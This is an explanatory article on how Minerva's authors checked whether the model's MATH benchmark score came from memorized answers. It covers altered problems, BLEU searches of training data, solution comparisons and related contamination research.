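# Minerva's altered-problem test for memorization on the MATH benchmark

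## The MATH benchmark, Minerva and the worry about memorized answers

Minerva is a family of language models, programs that generate text one fragment at a time. Google Research built it to solve mathematical and scientific problems and announced it on June 30, 2022. The largest version correctly answered 50.3% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark made up of a fixed set of high school competition problems. The previous best published score was 6.9%.

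A jump that large could come from memorized answers. Competition problems and their solutions circulate on the web, Google trained Minerva partly on web pages, and a model trained on the answers can score well without doing much mathematics. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) checked for memorization in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper that introduced Minerva. They searched part of the training data, altered twenty problems to see whether accuracy fell, and compared the model's solutions with the published ones. They found little evidence that memorization explained the score.

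### What MATH contains and where it came from

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) released 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution that ends in a boxed final answer. A program marks a model's final answer by comparing it with the boxed one, so nobody has to read the reasoning.

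In one level 4 geometry problem, the task is to find the area of the base of a circular fountain. A repair crew lays a 16-foot plank between two points on the rim, then a 10-foot plank from the middle of the first plank to the fountain's center. Half of the long plank, the short plank and a radius form a right triangle, so the radius squared is 8² + 10² = 164, and the area is 164π square feet.

People find these problems hard too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The language models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend held, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters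 (the numbers adjusted during training) to reach 40%. They concluded that large gains would probably require new algorithms.

Many of the problems in MATH come from the AMC and AIME, contests for American high school students. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), which introduced a later benchmark of college contest problems, names the Mathematical Association of America as the source of the MATH problems. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed readers to a page that has many of the problems, on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics.

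MATH overlaps with the company's material much more than a shared interest in old contests would explain. In January 2025 Art of Problem Solving (2025) sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. The company had compared MATH with Alcumus, its online practice system, and found that over 10,000 of the 12,500 problems matched almost word for word. According to the notice, its own staff had written all the solutions. The fountain problem dates from a 2005 contest and had been in Alcumus since June 2007. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now has a notice in place of the data, but other copies survive. Inspect Evals' *MATH*, a page in a UK government collection of AI tests, records a switch to one of them.

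Researchers call the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data *contamination*. It can happen in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four:

- A web crawler picks up the benchmark's own files.
- It picks up blog posts, teaching materials or solution write-ups that reproduce the problems.
- Developers fine-tune a model on question-and-answer collections that include benchmark-like items.
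- Somebody adds the test items on purpose, to raise a score.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for exact phrases in web-scale text, adds a simpler cause, which is that some benchmarks came from the internet. MATH is one such benchmark. A developer could keep every file of the benchmark out of the training data and still train on the fountain problem, because the problem was circulating long before the benchmark existed.

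### Minerva's training and scores

Google built Minerva from PaLM, its general-purpose language model, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained each version further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical text, with 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematical formulas and 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv. They also mixed in general text, about 5% of the total. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explained in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that standard text cleaning often strips out mathematical symbols. Minerva's training text kept them, so its equations were intact.

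To test Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues showed it four worked examples from MATH's training set, followed by a new problem. Minerva wrote a step-by-step solution without a calculator, and a program checked the final answer.

Lewkowycz and colleagues got their best scores with *majority voting*, which samples many solutions to a problem and returns the most common answer. The solutions can differ because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. Suppose it writes ten solutions to the fountain problem. Four reach the correct answer, 164π. Two get 356π by not halving the long plank, two get 36π by subtracting instead of adding, one gets 100π by using the short plank as the radius, and one gets 168π through an arithmetic error. A single solution picked at random would be right only 40% of the time, but the vote returns 164π. The method works because wrong solutions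 tend to give different answers while right ones agree. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. The team sampled 256 solutions per problem from the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

These are their results on MATH:

| Model size | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion parameters | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
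| 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The comparison with the old record of 6.9% makes Minerva look somewhat better than it should, because that record belonged to a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by 2022 standards. When Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, under the same conditions as Minerva, it scored 19.1%.

The comparison in the table's middle row is more telling. Minerva 62B is PaLM 62B with more training, which raised the score from 4.4% to 27.6% before any voting. The added training text was largely web pages full of mathematical notation, where one would expect to find old competition problems with their solutions, so the text that produced the gain is also the text most likely to have contained the answers.

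Checking only the final answer also leaves some room for luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B model's solutions to 100 random problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on incomplete or faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. These rates are too low to explain the jump in scores, but partial recall might also produce correct answers with bad reasoning.

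### Why forecasters cared

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters' central estimate for the best MATH score on June 30, 2022 was 12.7%. They expected 52% by the middle of 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. On June 30, 2022, Google announced that Minerva had scored 50.3%.

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's later review of the forecasting exercise, places the first year's results in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, meaning that the forecasters had given such high scores very little probability. The trend line from the original MATH paper also underestimated progress. It implied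 that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, but a model with 62 billion parameters had passed that score with the help of voting.

How Minerva got its answers matters for judging how fast AI was improving. If it worked them out, a skill that forecasters had expected in 2025 had arrived three years early. If it had memorized them, the forecasters might have been roughly right about the skill and wrong only about the score. But memorization would have to account for about three quarters of Minerva's correct answers to bring its score from 50.3% down to the forecast 12.7%. With less memorization than that, the score would overstate Minerva's skill, but the forecasters would still have underestimated that skill.

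### Contamination and memorization

The terms "contamination" and "memorization" often appear together because contamination makes it hard to tell whether a model can generalize or has merely memorized answers it has seen, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models. Contamination is a fact about the training data, whereas *memorization* here means that the model recalls the answer from training instead of working it out.

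Two models could both be contaminated by training on a web page containing the fountain problem and its solution. One might have learned how chords, midpoints and radii are related, and would have reached 164π without the page. The other might be unable to do any geometry but have memorized that this particular text ends in 164π. Both would get the same mark on the benchmark, although only the second would get it through memorization.

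Memorizing an answer also does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Data Contamination* (2022) reports an experiment with BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia mixed with labeled test items from a separate task, then compared its performance on test items it had seen and items it had not. They measured memorization by how well the model could fill in a hidden label, and what they called exploitation by how much better it did at the task itself. Exploitation occurred, and it depended on the model's size and on how often the test items had appeared in training, but some models memorized labels without exploiting them.

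Going by the token counts that Lewkowycz and colleagues give, the 62B Minerva model went through the mathematical web pages about three times during its extra training, while the 540B model did not complete a single pass. If any MATH problems were on those pages, the smaller model had more chances to memorize them. But the larger model had more capacity to memorize, so it is hard to say which was more likely to have done so.

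Researchers can define memorization by a model's behavior alone, which helps when nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data. *LogitTrace* (2025) counts a text as memorized if, after some prompt, the model gives it a high average log-probability per token and prefers it to every alternative by a set margin. In mathematics, a confident model could meet both conditions without having seen the solution, because some solutions are so short and standard that a competent solver would write them almost word for word.

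Lewkowycz and colleagues distinguished two forms of memorization that would undermine Minerva's score. In the strong form, the model has memorized the benchmark's own problems and solutions. For the fountain problem, it would reproduce the solution that Art of Problem Solving's staff wrote. In the weaker form, the model has memorized other answers to the same questions, such as a solution that a student posted on a homework site. The weaker form is harder to detect, because the model could give a correct answer in words that look nothing like the benchmark's solution without having worked it out.

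Minerva's developers did not count all recall as cheating. Its solutions depend heavily on remembered facts, such as the values of square roots and trigonometric identities, and in their view strong performance would combine such recall with real work in constructing a solution. One MATH problem asks for the speed of a particle whose position at time *t* is (3 sin(*t*/4), 3 cos(*t*/4)). The published solution uses the fact that the particle goes around a circle of radius 3 every 8π units of time, and divides the circumference by the period to get 3/4. Minerva differentiated the position to find the velocity, then used the identity sin² + cos² = 1 to simplify its length to 3/4. It must have learned the identity in training, as students do, but it did not follow the published solution.

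Soon after the paper's release, a reader in an online discussion raised the harder question of how much recall is acceptable. Google had showcased an answer in which Minerva gave the variance of the first *n* natural numbers as (*n*² − 1)/12, without deriving it. The formula is correct, but the reader, who had a mathematics degree, did not know it and doubted that a typical student would. The reader suspected that Minerva had memorized facts that are useful in exams but not much use elsewhere, and that this might have inflated its headline accuracy.

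This is weak evidence about the MATH score, because the question came from India's 2020 engineering entrance exam and was not a MATH problem. After stating the formula and a matching one for even numbers, Minerva still had to set up and solve two equations, which it did correctly. By the standard of Lewkowycz and colleagues, Minerva used recall to help solve the problem. But the reader had identified a possibility that neither of their two forms of memorization covers. A model with a large store of contest formulas could do better on MATH than on mathematics in general without having seen a single MATH problem. Searching the training data for the benchmark's problems would not reveal this, and changing the numbers in a problem probably would not either, since the formula works for any *n*.

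## How Minerva's authors tested for memorization

Lewkowycz and colleagues ran all three of their memorization checks on the 62B version of Minerva, which scored 43.4% on MATH with majority voting. The headline score of 50.3% came from the 540B model, so the checks are only indirect evidence about that score. The smaller model had seen the mathematical web pages more often but had less capacity to memorize them, so it could have memorized either more or less than the larger one.

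### Altering twenty problems

If Minerva had memorized answers to MATH problems, it should do worse when the problems are changed. To test this, Lewkowycz and colleagues randomly chose twenty problems that the model had answered correctly under majority voting. They changed each one by hand and worked out a new answer where necessary. They then compared the model's accuracy before and after the change, using 64 sampled solutions each time.

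A majority vote can be correct even when most of the individual solutions are wrong. Accuracy on an original problem could therefore be well below 100%, so altering the problem could raise it as well as lower it.

In the paper's example, a basketball player called Jenny makes twice as many free throws at each practice as at the one before, and she makes 48 at the fifth. The task is to find how many she made at the first. The published solution works backward, halving 48 four times to get 3. Minerva 62B's solution used *n* for the unknown number, set 2⁴ × *n* equal to 48, and also got 3. The 8B model halved 48 only once and answered 24.

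The researchers made four kinds of change, which turned Jenny's problem into these versions:

| Change | Resulting problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jenny's free throws double at each practice, and she makes 48 at the fifth | 3 |
| Small rewording | The same, with three-pointers in place of free throws | 3 |
| New numbers | Jenny's free throws triple at each practice, and she makes 54 at the third | 6 |
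| Large rewording | Roger practices tennis 10 times; his aces double each time, and he serves 48 at the fifth | 3 |
| Large rewording and new numbers | Roger practices tennis 10 times; his aces triple each time, and he serves 54 at the third | 6 |

The small rewording tests whether the model depends on the exact text of the question. It cannot detect recall that doesn't depend on exact wording, because a model that had memorized the answer to Jenny's problem, 3, would still be right. With the new numbers, that model would be wrong. The correct calculation now runs from 54 to 18 to 6, which is two steps shorter than the original. The large rewording tests how well the model answers a question that looks quite different from the original, and the last version combines a large rewording with new numbers.

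Lewkowycz and colleagues reported the results as scatter plots, without a table of accuracies. Each point represents one problem, with accuracy on the original version on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the altered version on the vertical axis. If the model solved a problem in 48 of 64 attempts before the change and 16 of 64 after it, the point would be at 75% on the horizontal axis and 25% on the vertical, far below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Widespread memorization would put many points in that region.

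For both the small rewordings and the new numbers, accuracy on the original and altered problems was correlated, "with no clear bias in favor of the original formulation". The researchers described this as suggestive of minimal memorization. The result for new numbers is more informative, because if Minerva had been recalling most of its answers, its accuracy on most of the twenty problems should have dropped sharply once the numbers changed. However, twenty problems are too few to detect a small amount of memorization.

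The two larger kinds of change lowered accuracy. The appendix describes "somewhat degraded performance" but gives no figure. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not treat the drop as clear evidence of memorization, because large changes made it harder to keep a problem's difficulty the same. They said they presented the result to encourage further research.

Roger's problem shows why they were cautious. It mentions 10 practices, a number that the solution does not need and that Jenny's problem does not contain. Minerva could have done worse on Roger's problem because the extra number made it harder, or because Minerva had memorized Jenny's problem and was less likely to match Roger's to it.

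The main text of the paper covers only the two smaller kinds of change. The same is true of the version that Lewkowycz and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Anyone who skipped the appendix would have concluded that altering the problems made no clear difference.

### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to a model can alter problems and compare its accuracy, but Google also had the training data, so the team could search it for the MATH problems directly. They chose the 100 correctly answered problems on which the 62B model's sampled solutions agreed most strongly, expecting that memorized problems would tend to be among them. They then compared each question and its published solution with chunks of the mathematical web pages.

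They measured the similarity of two texts with a *BLEU score*. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced the score in 2002 to grade machine translations against human ones. It starts from four fractions, *p*₁ to *p*₄: the share of the first text's single words that also occur in the second, then the share of its two-word, three-word and four-word sequences. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the second text, so nobody can get a high score by writing "the" seven times. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty *B* if the first text is too short:

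BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

If the first text has *c* words and the second has *r*, *B* is 1 when *c* is at least *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is less than *r*. Papineni and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, but the Minerva paper uses one from 0 to 100.

Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 250 training documents with the highest scores. Many came from homework help sites, the sort of place where old contest problems appear, and contained mathematics questions with solutions. None of these questions matched any of the 100 from MATH.

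The team acknowledged that some MATH problems can be found on the web, but concluded that these had not made it through their data collection. Their filtering makes this conclusion more plausible. They kept only pages whose underlying code contained one of two markers of mathematical formatting, then discarded the roughly 20% whose formulas were in a format they did not extract. This process would have excluded a page that gave Jenny's problem in plain text, with no formatted mathematics anywhere, but not a homework forum that formatted its formulas in the usual way.

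But the conclusion covers more than the search did. The 62B model answered about 2,170 of the 5,000 test problems correctly under majority voting, and the team looked for 100 of them. Solutions would also be expected to agree strongly on easy problems, which the model could solve without having seen them. A problem that the model had partly memorized and solved in a third of its attempts would not have been among the 100.

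The paper also gives two different accounts of the search. According to the main text, the chunks were 500 characters long and the researchers read 250 documents, while the appendix gives 500 words and 500 segments. The number read makes little difference, but the chunk length could matter a lot.

Jenny's problem and its published solution come to about 70 words. If a web page contained an exact copy, at most 70 words in a 500-word chunk could match, so *p*₁ could not exceed 14% and the BLEU score would be at most about 14. Swapping the two texts in the comparison would not help, because the penalty for shortness would push the score close to zero. A chunk of 500 characters holds only about 90 words, so the same copy could score nearly 80 if it did not straddle two chunks. With the longer chunks, the search could have ranked an exact copy of a short problem below a page that only shared a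 lot of mathematical phrasing with a longer problem.

The shorter length seems more likely to be correct. The appendix's histogram of the scores leaves out everything below 30, which would be a strange cutoff if exact copies of short problems could score no more than 14. Still, the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

The Minerva paper also does not describe any search of the rest of the training data. For the 21 billion tokens of arXiv papers, this probably matters little. The collection stopped in February 2021, a month before the paper introducing MATH appeared on arXiv, and research papers are unlikely to contain solutions to high school contest problems. PaLM's general training text, with more than 100 billion tokens, is a more likely source. But PaLM 62B scored only 4.4% on MATH after training on that text, so any answers in it had not helped PaLM much. They could still have helped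 Minerva if its extra training made them easier to use, and none of the scores rule this out.

BLEU measures shared wording, so it can also miss a problem that has been reworded without changing its meaning. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that "East Asian economy" scores badly against "economy of East Asia". The large rewording of Jenny's problem, which is about Roger, is a more extreme case. It has the same numbers, structure and answer as the original, but the longest sequences the two share are three words long ("twice as many" and "the previous practice"). That makes *p*₄ zero, and therefore the basic BLEU score too, so a search for Jenny's problem would have missed a page containing Roger's.

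Training on reworded test questions can greatly raise a model's score on the originals. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade school word problems. In one paraphrase, Janet's ducks "produce" 16 eggs each day instead of laying them, and Janet "consumes" three instead of eating them. A check for shared sequences of ten words did not flag this version. When Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases, its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. A few paraphrases scattered across the web would have a much smaller effect than this deliberate training on a reworded copy of the test.

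In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for naturally occurring duplicates, meaning items equivalent in content to problems in two coding benchmarks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. They counted a training item as a duplicate even if it posed a more general problem than the test item, so this figure should not be applied to Minerva. It does suggest that matching text is a poor way to find rewritten problems. The people who read Minerva's 250 documents could have recognized a paraphrase, but they read only documents selected using BLEU.

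Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on what the training data contained, although they did not present it as a memorization check. They trained the 8B versions of PaLM and Minerva on the 7,500 problems in MATH's official training set. PaLM's accuracy rose from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%, while Minerva's went from 14.1% to 13.4% at best. They suggested that this kind of training adds less when a model has already learned from good and varied text. That is reasonable, but the results are also consistent with another explanation, since Minerva would have had little to gain if its web pages already included many of the same problems.

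### Comparing Minerva's solutions with the published ones

A model that has memorized a solution may reproduce it nearly word for word. To check for this, Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled 256 solutions from the 62B model for each of the 5,000 test problems and used BLEU scores to compare the correct ones with the published solutions. For 160 problems, at least one sample scored 80 or more.

Most of these solutions were short. One exact match, with a score of 100, is a single line that computes the absolute value of a fraction: |*a*/*b*| = |*a*|/|*b*| = 6/4 = 3/2. There are few other ways to write that line, and the model attempted the problem 256 times.

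Even solutions that score 80 can use different methods. One problem is to simplify 3/√27. The published solution multiplies the top and bottom by √3, which gives 3√3/√81, then 3√3/9, then √3/3. Minerva rewrote √27 as 3√3, canceled the threes to get 1/√3, and then simplified that to √3/3. The two solutions scored 80.02 because they share so many symbols.

The 160 problems make up 3.2% of the test set. If Minerva had memorized the solutions to all of them and could not have solved any otherwise, its majority-vote score without memorization would be 40.2% instead of 43.4%, still far above PaLM 62B's 4.4%. Near-verbatim recall of the published solutions therefore cannot explain much of the result.

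The researchers also checked whether less exact copying was deciding the votes. They discarded every sample whose BLEU score was above a threshold, took the majority vote among the rest, and repeated this with lower and lower thresholds. Accuracy held up "even down to relatively low similarities". It would have fallen if the model had been getting its right answers by following the published solutions, because discarding the similar samples would have left mostly wrong ones. The test is fairly demanding because correct solutions probably resemble the published one more than incorrect solutions do, so the filter would tend to remove correct answers first. As with the altered problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the result as a graph without a table of figures.

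This evidence mainly concerns the strong form of memorization, recall of MATH's own solutions, and much less the weaker form, recall of solutions from elsewhere. Minerva's solution to the free-throw problem uses algebra and looks nothing like the published one, which works backward from 48 by repeated halving. The BLEU score against the published solution would be the same whether Minerva worked out the algebraic solution itself or learned it from another website.

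*Llemma* (2023), which introduced a later mathematics model, suggests that such alternative solutions are common on the web. It reports that in 49 of 100 hand-checked matches between MATH problems and web pages, the page gave a different solution but the same answer. The search of Minerva's training data could have found pages like these, but only for the 100 problems it covered and only if the wording was close enough. Changing the numbers tests for memorization without having to find the page. If Jenny triples her free throws at each practice and makes 54 at the third, the original answer, 3, is wrong no matter where the model learned it.

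## Does unchanged accuracy rule out memorization?

Lewkowycz and colleagues took similar accuracy on original and altered problems as a sign that Minerva had memorized little. That inference has three premises:

- A model that relies on memory does worse on the altered problem.
- The altered problem is as hard as the original.
- Twenty problems can speak for the whole benchmark.

Each of these is only partly true. They are true enough to show that memorization did not produce most of the 62B model's score, but memorization could still have added several points.

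### Does a model that relies on memory fail on altered problems?

The clearest evidence that unchanged accuracy rules out memorization comes from an experiment with deliberate contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

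The researchers then changed either the wording or the numbers in the test problems. Accuracy fell to about zero on both versions, regardless of model size. Either change was enough to reveal that these models could recite solutions without being able to do the mathematics.

A similar collapse occurred in a model that nobody had contaminated as an experiment. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had twelve PhD students alter 279 of the hardest MATH problems. In the simple alterations, the answer changed but the original method still worked. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers may use freely, and 115 came from the test set, which they are supposed to leave alone. Two of the 18 models tested, both specialized in mathematics, make an instructive pair:

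| Model | Source of the problems | Original | Simply altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| MetaMath-13B | Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Mathstral-7B | Training set | 43.3% | 42.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | Test set | 27.0% | 27.8% |

MetaMath solved 53 of the original training-set problems but only 12 of the altered ones. On the test set, it solved 6 of the original problems and 9 of the altered ones. Its advantage on the training set disappeared when the problems changed, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers.

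Mathstral also scored 16 percentage points higher on the training-set problems, but it kept nearly all of this advantage after the changes. The training-set problems do not seem to be much easier in general, since models as different as Gemma 2 9B and o1-mini scored about the same on both groups. The most likely explanation is that Mathstral had trained on these problems, or very similar ones, and had learned something that also worked with new numbers. Comparing only its original and altered scores would have shown a one-point drop and no sign of earlier training on the problems.

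The altered-problem test detects reliance on memory, which is different from exposure to the problems. Schaeffer's small models could not show this difference because they had no mathematical ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that in much larger models, contamination and mathematical ability would interact in ways their experiments could not observe. For example, a model might remember the answer to Jenny's free-throw problem but also be able to calculate it, so it would still pass when the numbers changed.

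In that case, memory has not inflated the model's score, because the model could have solved the original problem anyway. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), a statistical test for contamination, defines a model as contaminated only if its benchmark score is artificially high compared with its performance on similar problems, whatever its training data contained. This definition is the more useful one for judging how good Minerva was at mathematics, and altering problems is a sensible way to apply it.

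However, exposure can also raise a model's score on the altered problems, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens. For some of the models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test set. Accuracy jumped when these models were trained on the test questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens they scored about the same as the models trained without the test set.

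The contaminated models' advantage returned after further training on clean data. After training on worked solutions, they outperformed the uncontaminated models on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus, an altered version of the same benchmark. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, they did better on both, though by a smaller margin on GSM-Plus. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the contaminated models had benefited from good training material and from seeing the exact format of the test. Comparing GSM8K with GSM-Plus would therefore have understated the effect of exposure on these models. Minerva went through neither kind of further training, so this matters more for later models.

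### Memorized wording and memorized methods

The four kinds of alteration in the Minerva test can detect different kinds of memorization. A small rewording detects memorization tied to the exact text, as in Schaeffer's model, but it can miss the kind that Yang and colleagues produced by training a model on paraphrases.

Changing a problem's numbers makes a memorized answer wrong, but a model may still be able to solve the problem with a memorized method. Yang and colleagues found two GSM8K questions, one in the training set and one in the test set, that are essentially the same apart from the names and numbers. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to add the father's and brother's current ages. In the training question, Diane is 16, and the same relationships will hold when she turns 30.

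A model could learn a recipe from Diane's question: double the future age, add half the future age, then subtract twice the number of years until then. This correctly gives 60 + 15 − 28 = 47 for Diane and 48 + 12 − 10 = 50 for Emil, and it would keep working if somebody changed Emil's age again. Yang and colleagues warned that models trained on such pairs may fail outside the patterns they have seen, but left open whether such pairs should count as contamination.

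A test for memorized methods has to change a problem so that the old method stops working. Huang and colleagues did this in a second, hard set of alterations to the same 279 problems. In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first and third presenters both sit next to the second. The three still need consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

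Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got this problem wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of those failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the original reasoning to 1/12. OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, scored 94.3% on the 279 original problems, 95.0% on the simple alterations and 78.5% on the hard ones. All 18 models did worse on the hard alterations than on the originals.

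The PhD students were instructed to make the hard alterations require deeper understanding, so even a model with no memory of MATH should have done worse on them. The fall in scores alone therefore provides little evidence about memorization.

The mistakes are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization, such as applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still worked. But the sample is small, and it takes judgment to distinguish a memorized method from a careless reading of the question. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard problems repeated the original problem's answer, so recalling answers was not the main reason those models failed.

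None of Minerva's altered problems were like those in the hard set. Changing the numbers in Jenny's problem or replacing her with Roger didn't change the method needed to solve it. The results are therefore evidence against memorized answers, but they show little about how flexibly Minerva could use the methods it had learned.

### Were the altered problems as hard as the originals?

A model that has memorized nothing can still do worse on an altered problem if the alteration makes it harder. If the alteration makes the problem easier, a model can do just as well even though its memory of the original no longer helps. Jenny's problem takes two fewer steps with the new numbers, which could have hidden some of the accuracy lost when memory stopped helping.

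A change in difficulty can badly distort the result, as a much larger set of altered problems shows. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 MATH test problems as short programs that generate new versions with different values, and called the result MATH(). A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and three new versions. The "reasoning gap" was the percentage drop from the number of originals solved to this stricter count.

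The gaps ranged from 58% to 80%. GPT-4 had the smallest, as its count of solved problems fell from 1,299 to 541. The 58% figure understates the fall, because 239 of the 541 were problems that the researchers could not vary. Of the other 1,060 or so that GPT-4 had solved in their original form, it solved every version of only 302. Srivastava and colleagues described a gap of 100% as full memorization and zero as true reasoning. On that scale, these models would look like heavy memorizers.

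Part of the gap could come from requiring four correct answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem, original or new, and its mistakes are independent. It would solve 80% of the originals but only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the complete sets of four. The second rate is 49% lower than the first, even without memorization.

But independent mistakes cannot be the main explanation, because the gap was already close to its final size when the researchers used only one new version. If such mistakes had produced GPT-4's gap of 58%, a single new version should have given a gap of only about 25%. The new versions were consistently harder for the models than the originals, which could be because the models had memorized the originals or because the new versions had harder arithmetic.

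In one of the published examples, one spinner has sections labeled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another has sections labeled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The task is to find the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. There are 20 equally likely pairs, and a student can quickly find the seven that work, such as 2 × 5 and 4 × 3.

The program for this problem replaces "two-digit" with an even number of digits between 2 and 10 and chooses larger labels to match. If it picks six digits, most labels can have up to three digits, and the solver has to judge products such as 734 × 861. One label on the first spinner can be as large as 100,000 regardless of the number of digits chosen. The program can also add up to five labels to that spinner, but the text still describes it as having four sections.

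GPT-4 solved the original and answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its original answer had been spurious. But a model that understood the original could still have failed to solve the new versions, especially if it had to answer without writing out its steps. The researchers used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they cautioned that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps. They also acknowledged that their programs occasionally produced unreasonably large numbers.

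These results are for models from 2023, and the large gaps did not last. On the simple alterations in MATH-Perturb, GPT-4-turbo went from 57.0% to 55.2%, and apart from MetaMath no model showed a gap anywhere near those in MATH(). Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that newer models had become more robust, but changes in the test probably explain much of the improvement. GPT-4-turbo is closely related to GPT-4, and in MATH-Perturb people had checked every altered problem, and the models could write out their reasoning and had to solve only one new version of each problem.

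One way to account for unequal difficulty is to test other models on the same changes. Dekoninck and colleagues run a group of reference models on both the original benchmark and a comparison set, then fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison set. In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the original and 60% on the comparison set, a difference of 12 points. The curve predicts only 37% on the original for a model with that comparison score, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

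Lewkowycz and colleagues could have tried a rough version of this by giving the twenty problems and their alterations to davinci-002, which they had already run on MATH. If davinci-002 had also done worse on Roger's tennis problem than on Jenny's, that would probably have meant that the larger rewording made the problem harder. Davinci-002 might have memorized some MATH problems too, so the comparison would not have been conclusive, but it would have helped to interpret the fall in accuracy under the larger changes.

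For the smaller changes, the main risk is that gains and losses canceled out. Hou, Jiao and colleagues describe this problem in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), which concerns research that tries to suppress a contaminated model's recall and compares the result with a clean model. If the suppressed model scores too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average gap is zero even though its score on every question differs from the clean model's. They recommend sampling many answers to each question and comparing the scores question by question.

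The Minerva paper showed accuracy on each problem separately, estimated from 64 attempts, which is better than reporting two averages. But "no clear bias" describes the overall pattern. Accuracy could have fallen on a few problems because Minerva had memorized the originals, and risen on a few others because the new numbers were easier.

### Can twenty problems speak for the benchmark?

The Minerva paper does not estimate how much memorization a sample of twenty could miss, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that a share *f* of the 62B model's correct answers depended on memory, so that it would fail if the problems changed. If the researchers chose twenty of its correct answers at random, the chance that none of them depended on memory is (1 − *f*)²⁰. The following figures come from that formula and the model's score of 43.4%:

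| Share of correct answers that depended on memory | Contribution to the score | Chance that a random twenty includes none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 36% |
| 10% | 4.3 points | 12% |
| 14% | 6.1 points | 5% |
| 50% | 21.7 points | About 1 in a million |

The researchers would almost certainly have seen signs of memorization in the sample if half of the model's correct answers had come from it. If only 5% had, there would still have been a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no sign of it. At the common 5% significance level, the sample can rule out only that memorization accounted for about 14% or more of the correct answers, or about 6 of the model's 43.4 points.

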